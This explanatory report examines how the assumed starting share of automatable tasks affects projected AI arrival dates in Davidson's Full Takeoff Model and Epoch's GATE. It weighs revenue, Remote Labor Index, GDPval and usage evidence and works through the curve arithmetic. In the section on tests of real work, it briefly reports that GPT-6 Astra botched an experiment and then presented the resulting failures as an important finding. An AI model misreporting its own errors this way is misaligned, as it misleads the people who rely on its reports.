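# How the assumed starting level of automation changes projected AI arrival dates

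## What the models project and where the starting share enters

Compute-based forecasting models project when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a given fraction of the economy's work. A forecaster estimates how much computing power it takes to train AI to each level of ability, then projects when developers will be using that much. One such model is the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Another is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the research group Epoch AI described in *GATE* (2025). Each model assumes or implies a starting share, the fraction of tasks that AI can already do when the simulation begins. This report examines how much the projected dates depend on that share.

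### Effective compute

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A developer can get more out of a training run by spending more money, by buying hardware that performs more operations per dollar, or by finding algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. Davidson multiplies these together:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

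The software term compares today's algorithms with those of a base year. Davidson's base year is 2020, so effective compute is the number of operations that 2020 algorithms would have needed to get the same result. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which buys 10²⁶ FLOP. If its algorithms are ten times as efficient as 2020's, the run amounts to 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.

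An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. The better algorithms in the example contributed 1 OOM. Doubling the budget, the hardware and the software together would multiply effective compute by eight, or about 0.9 OOMs. The raw computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows by about one OOM a year.

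This way of counting makes the strong assumption that every algorithmic advance can be treated as a reduction in the computation needed. This implies that some amount of computing power, perhaps an absurdly large one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. Davidson allows the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with that hypothetical supply, but no new paradigm. Data is not a separate input. GATE makes similar simplifications but uses 2025 as its base year, so the same number of effective FLOP means something slightly different in the two models.

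### Which tasks count, and when AI can automate them

Davidson's forecasts concern cognitive tasks, which are any parts of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does. These go beyond office work and include, for a plumber, looking at and listening to the fault, choosing how to fix it, and deciding what to do from second to second.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the share of all earnings that people receive for doing it. For example, in an economy of two workers, an editor earns $60,000 a year and spends a quarter of the time proofreading, while a dispatcher earns $40,000 and never proofreads. Proofreading then has a weight of $15,000 out of $100,000, or 15 percent. The weights stay at their 2020 values, even if automation later makes a task nearly free.

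Here, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish this work within a year of making it a priority. An AI system that could draft a law firm's contracts only after three years of work on the firm's records would not qualify.

For AI to automate a task, it must be able to do the task, and there must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. A system that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would replace almost nobody if the world had only enough chips to run one copy. If people write a billion emails a day, the *Takeoff speeds report* counts email as automatable only once AI could write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Davidson found that a shortage of chips for running AI seldom holds automation back in the simulations,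 because a world with enough computing power to train such a system usually has enough to run a great many copies. The exception is a world in which training takes little computing power.

The milestones mark what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Regulation or caution might delay actual use by years.

### The two thresholds and the distance between them

AI reaches the 20 percent threshold when it could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, measured by economic value, and full automation when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent fairly arbitrary but gives reasons for it. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough for AI to pass 5 percent. By 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the economy, so measuring from there would start too late. Twenty percent is also easy to picture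 in dollars. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth about $10 trillion.

The full-automation requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median guess is 10³⁶ FLOP. The compute gap (Davidson's "effective FLOP gap") is the number of orders of magnitude by which that requirement exceeds the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20 percent of tasks. Davidson's best guess is 4, which puts the 20 percent threshold at 10³² FLOP. The automation curve is the assumed relation between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do, and it has to pass through both the 20 percent and 100 percent points.

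The evidence for a gap of 4 OOMs is thin, and Davidson treats anything from 1 to 8 as plausible. OpenAI's GPT-3 took a training run about 300 times as large as that of its predecessor, GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs, might take AI from 20 percent of tasks to all of them. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans, extrapolated far beyond the data, suggests about 2. But the comparison with brains assumes that ability lies on a single scale. AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others, in which case it could reach 20 percent with most of the progress needed for full automation still to be made.

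### From Bio Anchors to the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's figure for the full-automation requirement comes from an earlier forecast, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as Bio Anchors. It estimates how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train transformative AI, meaning AI that raises the rate of economic growth about tenfold. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, called anchors. The anchors given the most weight assume a neural network that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, and then extrapolate how much data a network of that size would need. The answer depends heavily on the "horizon length", roughly how long the network must work on a problem before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For horizons from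 about a second to several years, the median estimates run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Other anchors use the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the genome, and the computation done over the whole of evolution.

Cotra then projected the supply, assuming that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates and that spending rises. Transformative AI arrives when the supply meets the requirement. Bio Anchors doesn't include a starting share because it assumes that nothing AI does along the way affects the speed of progress. Its median date was in the 2050s, which now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, but algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

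Davidson kept the framework but added one order of magnitude to Cotra's median requirement, because he judged that doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's forum post about the report, describes two major changes. The first is that hardware and software improve in response to research spending instead of at fixed rates. The second is the automation feedback, in which AI that can do only part of the economy's work already speeds up later progress. Because of this feedback, the share of tasks that AI can do at each moment now affects the projection.

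The FTM's inputs include the full-automation requirement, the compute gap, the growth of investment, the returns to hardware and software research, and how much the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses the automation curve to find the share of tasks AI can do. That share enters three production functions, set out in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function combines human labour, capital and AI. Their output determines how much better and more plentiful the chips and algorithms are at the next step. Investment grows faster after "wake-up", which by default occurs when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks. For instance, the growth rate of the people and equipment in hardware research rises from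 about 4 percent a year to about 17 percent. The model produces year-by-year paths for software, hardware, spending, effective compute and economic output, along with the dates of the two thresholds. Epoch AI wrote the code. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs and run the model.

The FTM calculates the starting share from where the largest existing training run falls on the automation curve, rather than taking it as an input. Davidson uses the share to check randomly drawn sets of inputs, and redraws any set that implies AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy.

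### GATE

GATE combines an automation curve with a standard model of economic growth. One module turns investment into effective compute, a second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which is reinvested. The user's inputs include the full-automation requirement, the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly, and how easily one kind of work can substitute for another. The model outputs paths for output, consumption, investment, the division of computing power between training and running AI, and the share of tasks automated. GATE differs most from the FTM in how it treats investment. Davidson sets the growth of spending before and after wake-up by judgement. In GATE, a forward-looking planner chooses investment to maximize discounted consumption over time, so if the planner expects automation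 to pay off, chip building starts before it arrives.

GATE also takes the starting share as an explicit input, with a default of 10 percent. This share covers all labour tasks, both cognitive and manual, so it is slightly different from what a starting share in the FTM would be. The user sets the steepness of the curve separately, by choosing the fraction of the gap between today's largest training run and the full-automation requirement over which automation rises.

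### Why the question needs more than one number

The automation curve plots the share of tasks against effective compute, measured in OOMs. Today's AI is a point on the curve, and the starting share is the height of that point. Further right, the curve crosses 20 percent, and it later reaches 100 percent at the full-automation requirement. The compute gap is the horizontal distance between those two points. For a curve of a given shape, any three of these quantities determine the fourth: today's effective compute, the starting share, the compute gap and the full-automation requirement.

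Davidson's figures show how tight the link is. The largest training run as of July 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, which is 24.5 on a scale of OOMs. The 20 percent threshold is at 32, another 7.5 OOMs along. The compute gap adds 4, and the total is the full-automation requirement:

24.5 + 7.5 + 4 = 36

Suppose someone surveys what AI can do and finds a larger share than the curve had implied, large enough to put AI only 5 OOMs (a number invented for this example) short of the 20 percent threshold. The left side now adds up to 33.5, so something else has to change. Perhaps the compute gap is 6.5 OOMs, because partial automation is easier than Davidson thought but full automation is as hard as he estimated. The gap could instead be 4 OOMs, with full automation needing only 10³³·⁵ FLOP. Or both of Davidson's thresholds could be right, and today's training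 runs could be worth 2.5 OOMs more than estimated, perhaps because algorithms have improved more than anyone had measured. All three explanations fit the survey result, but they lead to different forecasts.

The same thing can happen in GATE without the user noticing. If a user changes only the starting share, the curve starts at a different height and crosses 20 percent at a different amount of compute, so the compute gap, as Davidson defines it, also changes.

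We therefore can't say how sensitive the date is to the starting share without specifying which other quantities stay fixed. The same is true of the compute gap, since widening it by one order of magnitude can mean either that AI reaches 20 percent of tasks with a tenth of the compute or that full automation needs ten times as much.

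## Choosing a value for the share of tasks AI can already do

Nobody has measured the starting share directly, since that would mean checking every cognitive task in the economy. Forecasters have to infer it from what customers pay for AI, how well AI does on real work, and records of how people use it. For late 2026, this evidence supports a share of roughly 1 to 10 percent.

### Revenue

Davidson used revenue to check how much the AI of 2022 and 2023 could do. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so 1 percent of tasks is worth

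1% × $50 trillion = $500 billion a year

Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, or 0.02 to 0.2 percent of all wages. Davidson didn't know how reliable these estimates were, but even the highest was far below $500 billion, which is 1 percent of wages, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks.

AI companies now earn much more. Two writers at Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Annualized revenue is recent sales extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's part of the August total was $65 billion. OpenAI had reached $50 billion by the end of November, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs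 Growth*. Adding these two figures, although they are four months apart, gives $115 billion:

$115 billion ÷ $50 trillion = 0.23%

OpenAI and Anthropic also count their sales differently, as Mills explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). When a customer buys AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI records only its portion of certain partner sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue would be about $70 billion, which raises the total to $135 billion and the share to 0.27 percent. Some other AI companies resell models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so adding their revenue to the total would count some sales twice. Without double counting, the rest of the industry would need another $365 billion in revenue to bring the share to 1 percent.

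These results are only slightly above the top of Davidson's range for 2023. But revenue probably understates the share, because customers buy AI when it costs less than the labour it replaces. If AI costs a quarter of what people would have earned for the same work, $115 billion of revenue corresponds to $460 billion of labour, or 0.9 percent of the total. If it costs a tenth, the share is 2.3 percent. Prices this low are plausible. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimated that ten rented AI chips, at $1 an hour each, perform about as many operations per second as a human brain, and many professionals earn far more than $10 an hour.

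Other errors make the share look too large. Some customers pay for things nobody previously earned a wage for, such as companionship from a chatbot. Others pay for help with work they still do themselves. Revenue also rises and falls for commercial reasons. OpenAI's revenue grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters, then was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, but that doesn't mean AI stopped becoming more capable.

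### Tests on real work

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied projects, and that the researchers kept 240 of the projects after review. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some much larger projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

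The AI receives the client's instructions and files, works alone, and hands in a finished product. Three people compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects, according to Mazeika's *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The best score has since risen to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved this score, about twice that of the company's Opus 4.8. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the new result to July 2026 and puts it at 16.1 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then.

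The RLI overstates the economy-wide share in one respect, because it leaves out much of what makes jobs hard to automate. It covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes anything that involves talking with the client, physical labour, or results that take months to judge, and it supplies all the necessary files at the start.

The score is too low in other respects. The AI gets no credit for a project unless the whole product is acceptable. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but a client would have rejected it because the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. Davidson counts the smallest subtasks separately, and would give AI credit for any part of the ring it could reliably model. The projects also disproportionately involve images, video and sound, which AI handles less well than text.

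The score weights every project equally, while Davidson weights tasks by wages. The difference would matter if AI passed mainly on small, cheap jobs, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so weighting by hours would probably not lower the score much. The test also gives a rough idea of what AI costs compared with labour. The researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, about a quarter of what freelancers charged on average. At that ratio, the revenue calculation gives about 1 percent.

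GDPval, a test from OpenAI, gives a very different impression. Experts wrote 1,320 tasks based on 44 occupations, which OpenAI chose from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. A typical task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment company, and the average task takes a professional seven hours. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the experts preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 60 percent of the time and rated the two equal another 14 percent of the time. By this measure, AI matched or beat professionals on 74 percent of tasks.

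In the same month, the best score on the RLI was 4 percent. Both tests cover digital work and rely on human judges, so most of the difference must come from the kind of task. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that takes less than a day, while many RLI projects require days of detailed work on a video or a 3D model. Neither figure represents the whole economy. GDPval also has a strong upward bias, because the instructions contain nearly everything the AI needs to know. Employees often have to find out what their manager wants, search through disorganised files, and revise their work after feedback. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would show that people can delegate more of their work, not that AI can do entire jobs.

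Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own work, giving six models eleven tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff, but Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In November, Epoch published results for newer models, and again none met the standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

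AI can already do some of Epoch's work. The researchers had removed the task of making simple charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If eleven tasks remained after the removal, AI could do one of the original twelve, or about 8 percent. The sample is tiny and comes from a single research organisation, but a test that drops each task once AI can do it will always understate the share.

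AI graders can add further error. When the Center for AI Safety tried one on the RLI, it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of projects, while human judges passed the model on 6.25 percent. The grader's results had agreed with human judgments of earlier models, so a grader that has been accurate may not stay accurate as models improve.

### Records of use

Records of AI use show where AI has entered the economy and whether people hand over their tasks or only get help with them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) compares usage with employment in each occupation and finds that employment trends were correlated with how much people used AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they used it to augment their own work. The lab also tracks twelve indicators of whether AI is transforming the whole economy, and as of May 2026 seven showed no evidence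 that it was.

Such records are difficult to turn into a starting share. If some accountants ask a chatbot about tax rules, the records link AI to that task, even if most accountants never ask and those who do still fill in the forms themselves. Counting every such task would make the share much too large. However, the records leave out work that AI could do but nobody has yet asked it to do.

Records from AI laboratories need even more conversion. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory reports that AI writes 90 percent of its code, and that writing code used to take 30 percent of its engineers' paid time. AI then does at most 27 percent of the engineers' work, and less if they now spend more time reviewing code. This result would still apply only to engineers at that laboratory.

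### Three mistakes in reading the evidence

AI may be able to do a larger share of AI research than of the economy's work as a whole, so using the research share for the whole economy could set the starting value too high. Davidson assumes that hardware and software research is somewhat easier to automate than other work. In some of his simulations, the gap is large enough that AI can do most research tasks by the time it can do 20 percent of tasks in the economy. Clark uses tests of how well AI writes low-level programs for AI chips to judge how well it can help build its successors. This work matters a great deal for the speed of AI progress, but very few people do it for a living.

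Software engineering is a much larger occupation than AI research, but it is also a small part of the world economy. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Multiplying these gives about $226 billion a year, or 0.45 percent of world wages. Even if AI could do all of that work, the starting share would rise by less than half a percentage point.

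The choice of tasks in a test can cause the same confusion. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers chip design, cybersecurity, software engineering and other fields where the best models might be especially valuable. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for comparing advanced models, but a score of 50 percent on GDPx wouldn't mean that AI can do half the economy's work.

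The FTM calculates automation separately for research and for the rest of the economy. If AI can do 40 percent of a laboratory's tasks and someone enters 40 percent as the economy-wide share, the simulation starts with AI already past the 20 percent threshold. The more recent AI Futures Model doesn't require converting a laboratory share into an economy-wide one, because its developers calibrate it to how much AI speeds up researchers.

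The models' starting value is the share of tasks AI could readily automate, so using the share companies have already automated is also a mistake. Davidson's definition gives organisations a year to adapt, so the relevant revenue is what today's AI could earn a year from now if companies prioritised adopting it. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If it could triple again with no improvement in the AI models, the estimate of about 1 percent, which already allows for AI costing less than labour, would become about 3 percent. This is probably too high, because better AI models accounted for some of the past growth.

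The opposite error is to count every task AI can do in a demonstration. AI can't "readily" do a task if using it would be unprofitable, and Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of Fable 5.2. A cheaper model might do some of those tasks, but testing only the most capable model can't show this.

Finally, forecasters may count tasks that AI assists with as tasks that it does. Epoch AI recounts that one of its researchers, Anson Ho, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for its newsletter and gave the model about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The final draft was readable, but it had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. This would appear in a record of AI use as help with writing an article, even though it saved Ho no work.

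Assistance that does save work should count in part. Suppose an analyst used to spend ten hours on a report, and now spends one hour instructing an AI system and six hours checking and correcting its draft. AI has helped with the entire report but saved only three hours, so at most 30 percent of the report's weight belongs in the starting share. The 65 percent score in Epoch's test doesn't measure how much work AI would save, since the remaining 35 percent of the requirements might take a person longer than all the others combined. Hong and colleagues give the same warning about their results.

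### A range for late 2026

The revenue evidence supports a share of about 1 to 3 percent, after allowing for low prices and a year of further adoption. The RLI supports a higher one. Suppose that AI can do 15.8 percent of the work in the 23 Upwork categories the test covers and nothing in the other 41, and that all 64 are equally important:

15.8% × 23/64 = 5.7%

Upwork doesn't represent the world economy, and its categories aren't equal in size. AI can probably do some of the work in the excluded categories, and if it can do about 7 percent, the total rises to 10 percent. Newer models could also raise the total. If the best RLI score has doubled since July, the total is about 11 percent even if AI can do none of the work in the excluded categories.

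A share of 20 percent is much harder to defend. By the same calculation, AI would have to do about 22 percent of the excluded work, which is more than Fable 5 managed on the projects the researchers selected as suitable for testing. GDPval could support a 20 percent share only if tasks like those in the test make up at least 27 percent of all cognitive work by wages (74 percent of 27 percent is 20 percent) and AI does them as well in real workplaces as in the test.

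The most reasonable single estimate of the starting share is about 5 percent. A later worked example uses 2.5 percent for the AI of 2024. Both are above the 1 percent limit that Davidson placed on his random draws. That limit suited 2023, but using it to run the FTM from late 2026 would exclude most of the plausible range.

The arithmetic in later sections uses 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent as test values. The FTM's wake-up is at 6 percent. At 20 percent, AI has already reached the first of Davidson's two thresholds. The last column of the table shows the $115 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn as a percentage of the wages each share represents. A low percentage means that AI must be very cheap compared with labour, or that companies do not yet use most of what it can do.

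| Starting share | Wages represented, per year | Evidence that supports it | AI revenue as a percentage of those wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 billion | Current revenue, if AI costs about a quarter as much as the labour it replaces | 23% |
| 5% | $2.5 trillion | The July 2026 RLI score, if AI can do almost nothing in the excluded categories | 4.6% |
| 10% | $5 trillion | The RLI, if newer models score about twice as high or AI can do 7% of the excluded work; also GATE's default, though that covers manual work too | 2.3% |
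| 20% | $10 trillion | GDPval, if similar tasks make up 27% of cognitive work and AI does them equally well in practice | 1.2% |

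## Locating the starting share on the compute curve and choosing what to hold fixed

To use a starting share, a forecaster has to convert it into the number of OOMs of effective compute that separate today's AI from the 20 percent threshold and from full automation. The FTM does this with its automation curve. Two inputs, the full-automation requirement and the compute gap, determine the curve's shape, so the conversion takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but deciding what to hold fixed when the share changes is harder.

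### The curve in the Full Takeoff Model

Let T be the full-automation requirement in OOMs, so T = 36 means 10³⁶ FLOP, and let G be the compute gap. The model's code divides the gap into sevenths and places six points on the curve. The last column of the table shows where these points fall under Davidson's best guesses, T = 36 and G = 4.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute needed, in OOMs | With T = 36 and G = 4 |
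|---|---|---|
| First task | T − 1.5G | 30.0 |
| 5% | T − 9.5G/7 | 30.6 |
| 10% | T − 8.5G/7 | 31.1 |
| 20% | T − G | 32.0 |
| 50% | T − 4G/7 | 33.7 |
| 100% | T | 36.0 |

Straight lines join neighbouring points. For example, 35 percent is halfway between 20 and 50 percent, so its requirement is halfway between 32 and 33.7, or about 32.9. The FTM represents the economy as dozens of tasks, and AI trained with less than T − 1.5G can't do any of them.

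The curve gets steeper as it rises. With a gap of 4, each extra OOM adds about 9 percentage points to the share while the share is below 10 percent, 12 points between 10 and 20 percent, 17.5 points between 20 and 50 percent, and 22 points after that. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that Davidson wanted this shape because recent OOMs of training had unlocked very few tasks. He also wanted the distance from about 1 percent to 20 percent to be half the distance from 20 percent to 100 percent. On the curve above, the first distance is 0.47G, close to the half he wanted. The report calls the method of filling in the other points "pretty hacky". The part of the curve below 20 percent, which includes today's AI, is the most open to objection.

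These requirements cover training only. The *Takeoff speeds report* also gives each task a requirement for the computing power needed to run the AI. These requirements span a smaller range, from about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 20 percent of tasks to 10¹⁷ for all of them. The range is smaller partly because a tenfold increase in the compute used to run a model typically comes with a hundredfold increase in training compute, and partly because training AI on longer tasks takes more compute but doesn't increase the compute needed to run it. Since a shortage of chips for running AI seldom holds back automation in the simulations, the distances below include only training compute.

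### Converting a share into a distance

The distance to full automation is T minus the effective compute behind today's best AI. At the first task, the distance is 1.5G. At 10 percent, it is 8.5G/7, or about 1.21G. The difference is 2G/7, and the curve is straight between these two points, so each percentage point covers a tenth of that, or G/35. If the starting share is s percent, and s is no more than 10, then

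distance to full automation = (1.5 − s/35) × G

The 20 percent threshold is G short of full automation, so the distance to that threshold is G less:

distance to the 20 percent threshold = (0.5 − s/35) × G

At a share of 20 percent, the distances are G and zero. Between 10 and 20 percent the curve is slightly steeper, and each percentage point covers 3G/140 instead of G/35. With a gap of 4, the four test values give these distances:

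| Starting share | OOMs to the 20 percent threshold | OOMs to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 4.0 |

If AI can do 5 percent of tasks today, it will reach the 20 percent threshold when the largest training run uses about 27 times as much effective compute as today's largest run, and full automation when it uses about 270,000 times as much. Davidson's wake-up, at 6 percent of tasks, is only 0.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute away.

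T does not appear in either formula, so a forecaster who knows the share and the gap can calculate the distance to full automation without first estimating the total compute it needs. Adding that distance to today's effective compute then gives T. Davidson works in the opposite direction, starting with an estimate of T from Bio Anchors. The medians of the main anchors in Bio Anchors cover about 7 OOMs, so avoiding them would be a considerable advantage. But the answer then depends heavily on G, for which the evidence is also thin.

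### A larger share with the same gap

Suppose a forecaster had assumed a starting share of 1 percent and now finds evidence for 10 percent, but has no reason to change the gap of 4 OOMs. Nine percentage points at 4/35 of an OOM each come to

9 × 4/35 = 1.03 OOMs

Both distances shrink by this amount, because the two thresholds are still 4 OOMs apart. The reduction is only 17 percent of the original 5.9 OOM distance to full automation, but 55 percent of the original 1.9 OOM distance to the 20 percent threshold.

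Either both thresholds need about a tenth of the compute the forecaster had believed, or today's training runs provide about ten times as much effective compute as the forecaster had believed. The remaining distance to each threshold is the same either way. But in the second case, effective compute has been growing faster than the forecaster thought, and extrapolating that growth gives earlier dates.

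With a gap of 4, each percentage point below 10 percent corresponds to 0.114 OOMs, or about a 30 percent increase in effective compute. We can use this to judge how accurately the share needs to be measured. If the true share is 8 percent and a forecaster uses 5 percent, the error is 0.34 OOMs. That is only 6 percent of the estimated distance to full automation, which hardly matters when the gap itself could be anywhere from 1 to 8, but it is 24 percent of the estimated distance to the 20 percent threshold.

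The evidence for late 2026 supports a share between 1 and 10 percent. Raising the share from 1 to 10 percent shortens the distance to full automation by 1 OOM, from 5.9 to 4.9. Other uncertainties in the FTM are at least this large. AI often does better with longer to think, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best, and Davidson estimates that this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. The same increase in the share more than halves the distance to the 20 percent threshold.

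### A larger share with the same requirement

A different forecaster might trust both the Bio Anchors estimate of T and the measurements of today's training runs. The distance to full automation is the difference between them, so no discovery about what AI can already do will change it. If the share turns out to be larger, the gap has to absorb the difference:

G = (T − today's effective compute) ÷ (1.5 − s/35)

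This holds for shares above zero and up to 10 percent. At 20 percent, AI is already at the threshold, so the gap is the whole remaining distance. The next table again starts from a share of 1 percent and a gap of 4 OOMs, and keeps the distance to full automation at 5.9 OOMs.

| Starting share | Gap it implies, in OOMs | OOMs to the 20 percent threshold | OOMs to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
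| 1% | 4.0 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 5.9 | 0 | 5.9 |

The 20 percent threshold moves closer by nearly as much as it did with a fixed gap. At a share of 10 percent, it is 1.0 OOMs away, compared with 0.9 before, because a wider gap stretches the whole curve, including the part between 10 and 20 percent.

For the 20 percent threshold, it makes little difference whether the forecaster fixes the gap or the requirement. For full automation, starting at 10 percent instead of 1 percent removes an OOM from the remaining distance if the gap is fixed, but changes nothing if the requirement is fixed. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every measurement of today's AI and still disagree about whether those measurements should change the forecast for full automation.

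Which of them has the better case depends on where their estimates came from. A survey showing that AI can draft invoices or make simple charts doesn't bear directly on the biological comparisons behind T, so a forecaster who finds those comparisons convincing has a reason to keep T fixed, while one who doubts them has little reason to. The survey doesn't contradict Davidson's evidence for G either, but it does contradict the combination of T, G and today's effective compute, so the forecaster has to decide which of the three to trust least.

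The date of full automation can change even if the distance to it does not, because of the automation feedback. With a larger gap, AI does more of the research at each point along the way, so progress speeds up sooner. Davidson reports that, for a given full-automation requirement, a larger gap brings full automation earlier.

### A wider gap with the same share

If the starting share stays fixed and the gap G changes, both distances change in proportion to G. For a starting share of 5 percent, the formulas give 0.36G to the 20 percent threshold and 1.36G to full automation. The table covers the range that Davidson considers plausible.

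| Compute gap, in OOMs | OOMs to the 20 percent threshold | OOMs to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 10.9 |

In this case, today's effective compute and today's share are both known, so the gap can only widen if T rises, which puts full automation further away. Each extra OOM in the gap raises T by 1.36 OOMs. Davidson's comparison holds T fixed, so a wider gap lowers the 20 percent threshold instead.

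Suppose two forecasters start with a share of 5 percent and a gap of 4, which puts full automation 5.4 OOMs away. Both then raise the gap to 6. The first keeps the share at 5 percent, which moves full automation out to 8.1 OOMs. The second changes the gap in the FTM but leaves T and today's compute as they were. Full automation is still 5.4 OOMs away, but the 20 percent threshold is now 6 OOMs below T, which means AI passed it 0.6 OOMs ago. On the new curve, AI can already do about 27 percent of all cognitive tasks. By changing an assumption about the future, the second forecaster has also, perhaps without noticing, made a claim about the present that current evidence doesn't support.

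The formulas also let us compare uncertainty about the share with uncertainty about the gap. With a gap of 4, varying the share from 1 to 10 percent puts full automation between 4.9 and 5.9 OOMs away. With a share of 5 percent, varying the gap from 3.6 to 4.3 would produce the same spread. Nobody knows the gap that precisely, so it is much the larger source of uncertainty for full automation. The distance to the 20 percent threshold ranges from 0.9 to 1.9 OOMs over the same range of shares, and the gap would have to vary from 2.4 to 5.3 to produce that spread. Davidson's range for the gap is wider still, but the two uncertainties are of similar importance for this threshold.

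### Why the default settings start at zero

The formulas work only if AI can already do at least one task on the curve. With Davidson's default settings it can't. The first task is at T − 1.5G:

36 − 1.5 × 4 = 30

The largest training run of July 2022 was at 24.5 on the same scale. Unlocking the first task would have required a run more than 300,000 times as large, so the curve gives a starting share of zero.

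A share of zero gives almost no information about the distance to full automation. When the first task is automated, that distance would be 1.5G, or 6 OOMs. In the default simulation it is 11.5 OOMs today, and it could be 7 or 20 with the share still at zero. The share would also have been zero if the 2022 run had been 10,000 times as large, or if the gap G had been 1 or 7 OOMs instead of 4. T and today's effective compute alone determine the distances.

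The inputs to the FTM reflect this. Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, which gives instructions for running the code, lists full_automation_requirement and flop_gap as parameters but has none for the starting share. It also explains how to run a sensitivity analysis, which moves each parameter between a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value while the others stay at their best guesses. In his own analysis of this kind, Davidson found that the full-automation requirement had the most influence on the time between the two thresholds, followed by the gap. The starting share isn't on his list because it was never an input, so its absence is not evidence that it is unimportant.

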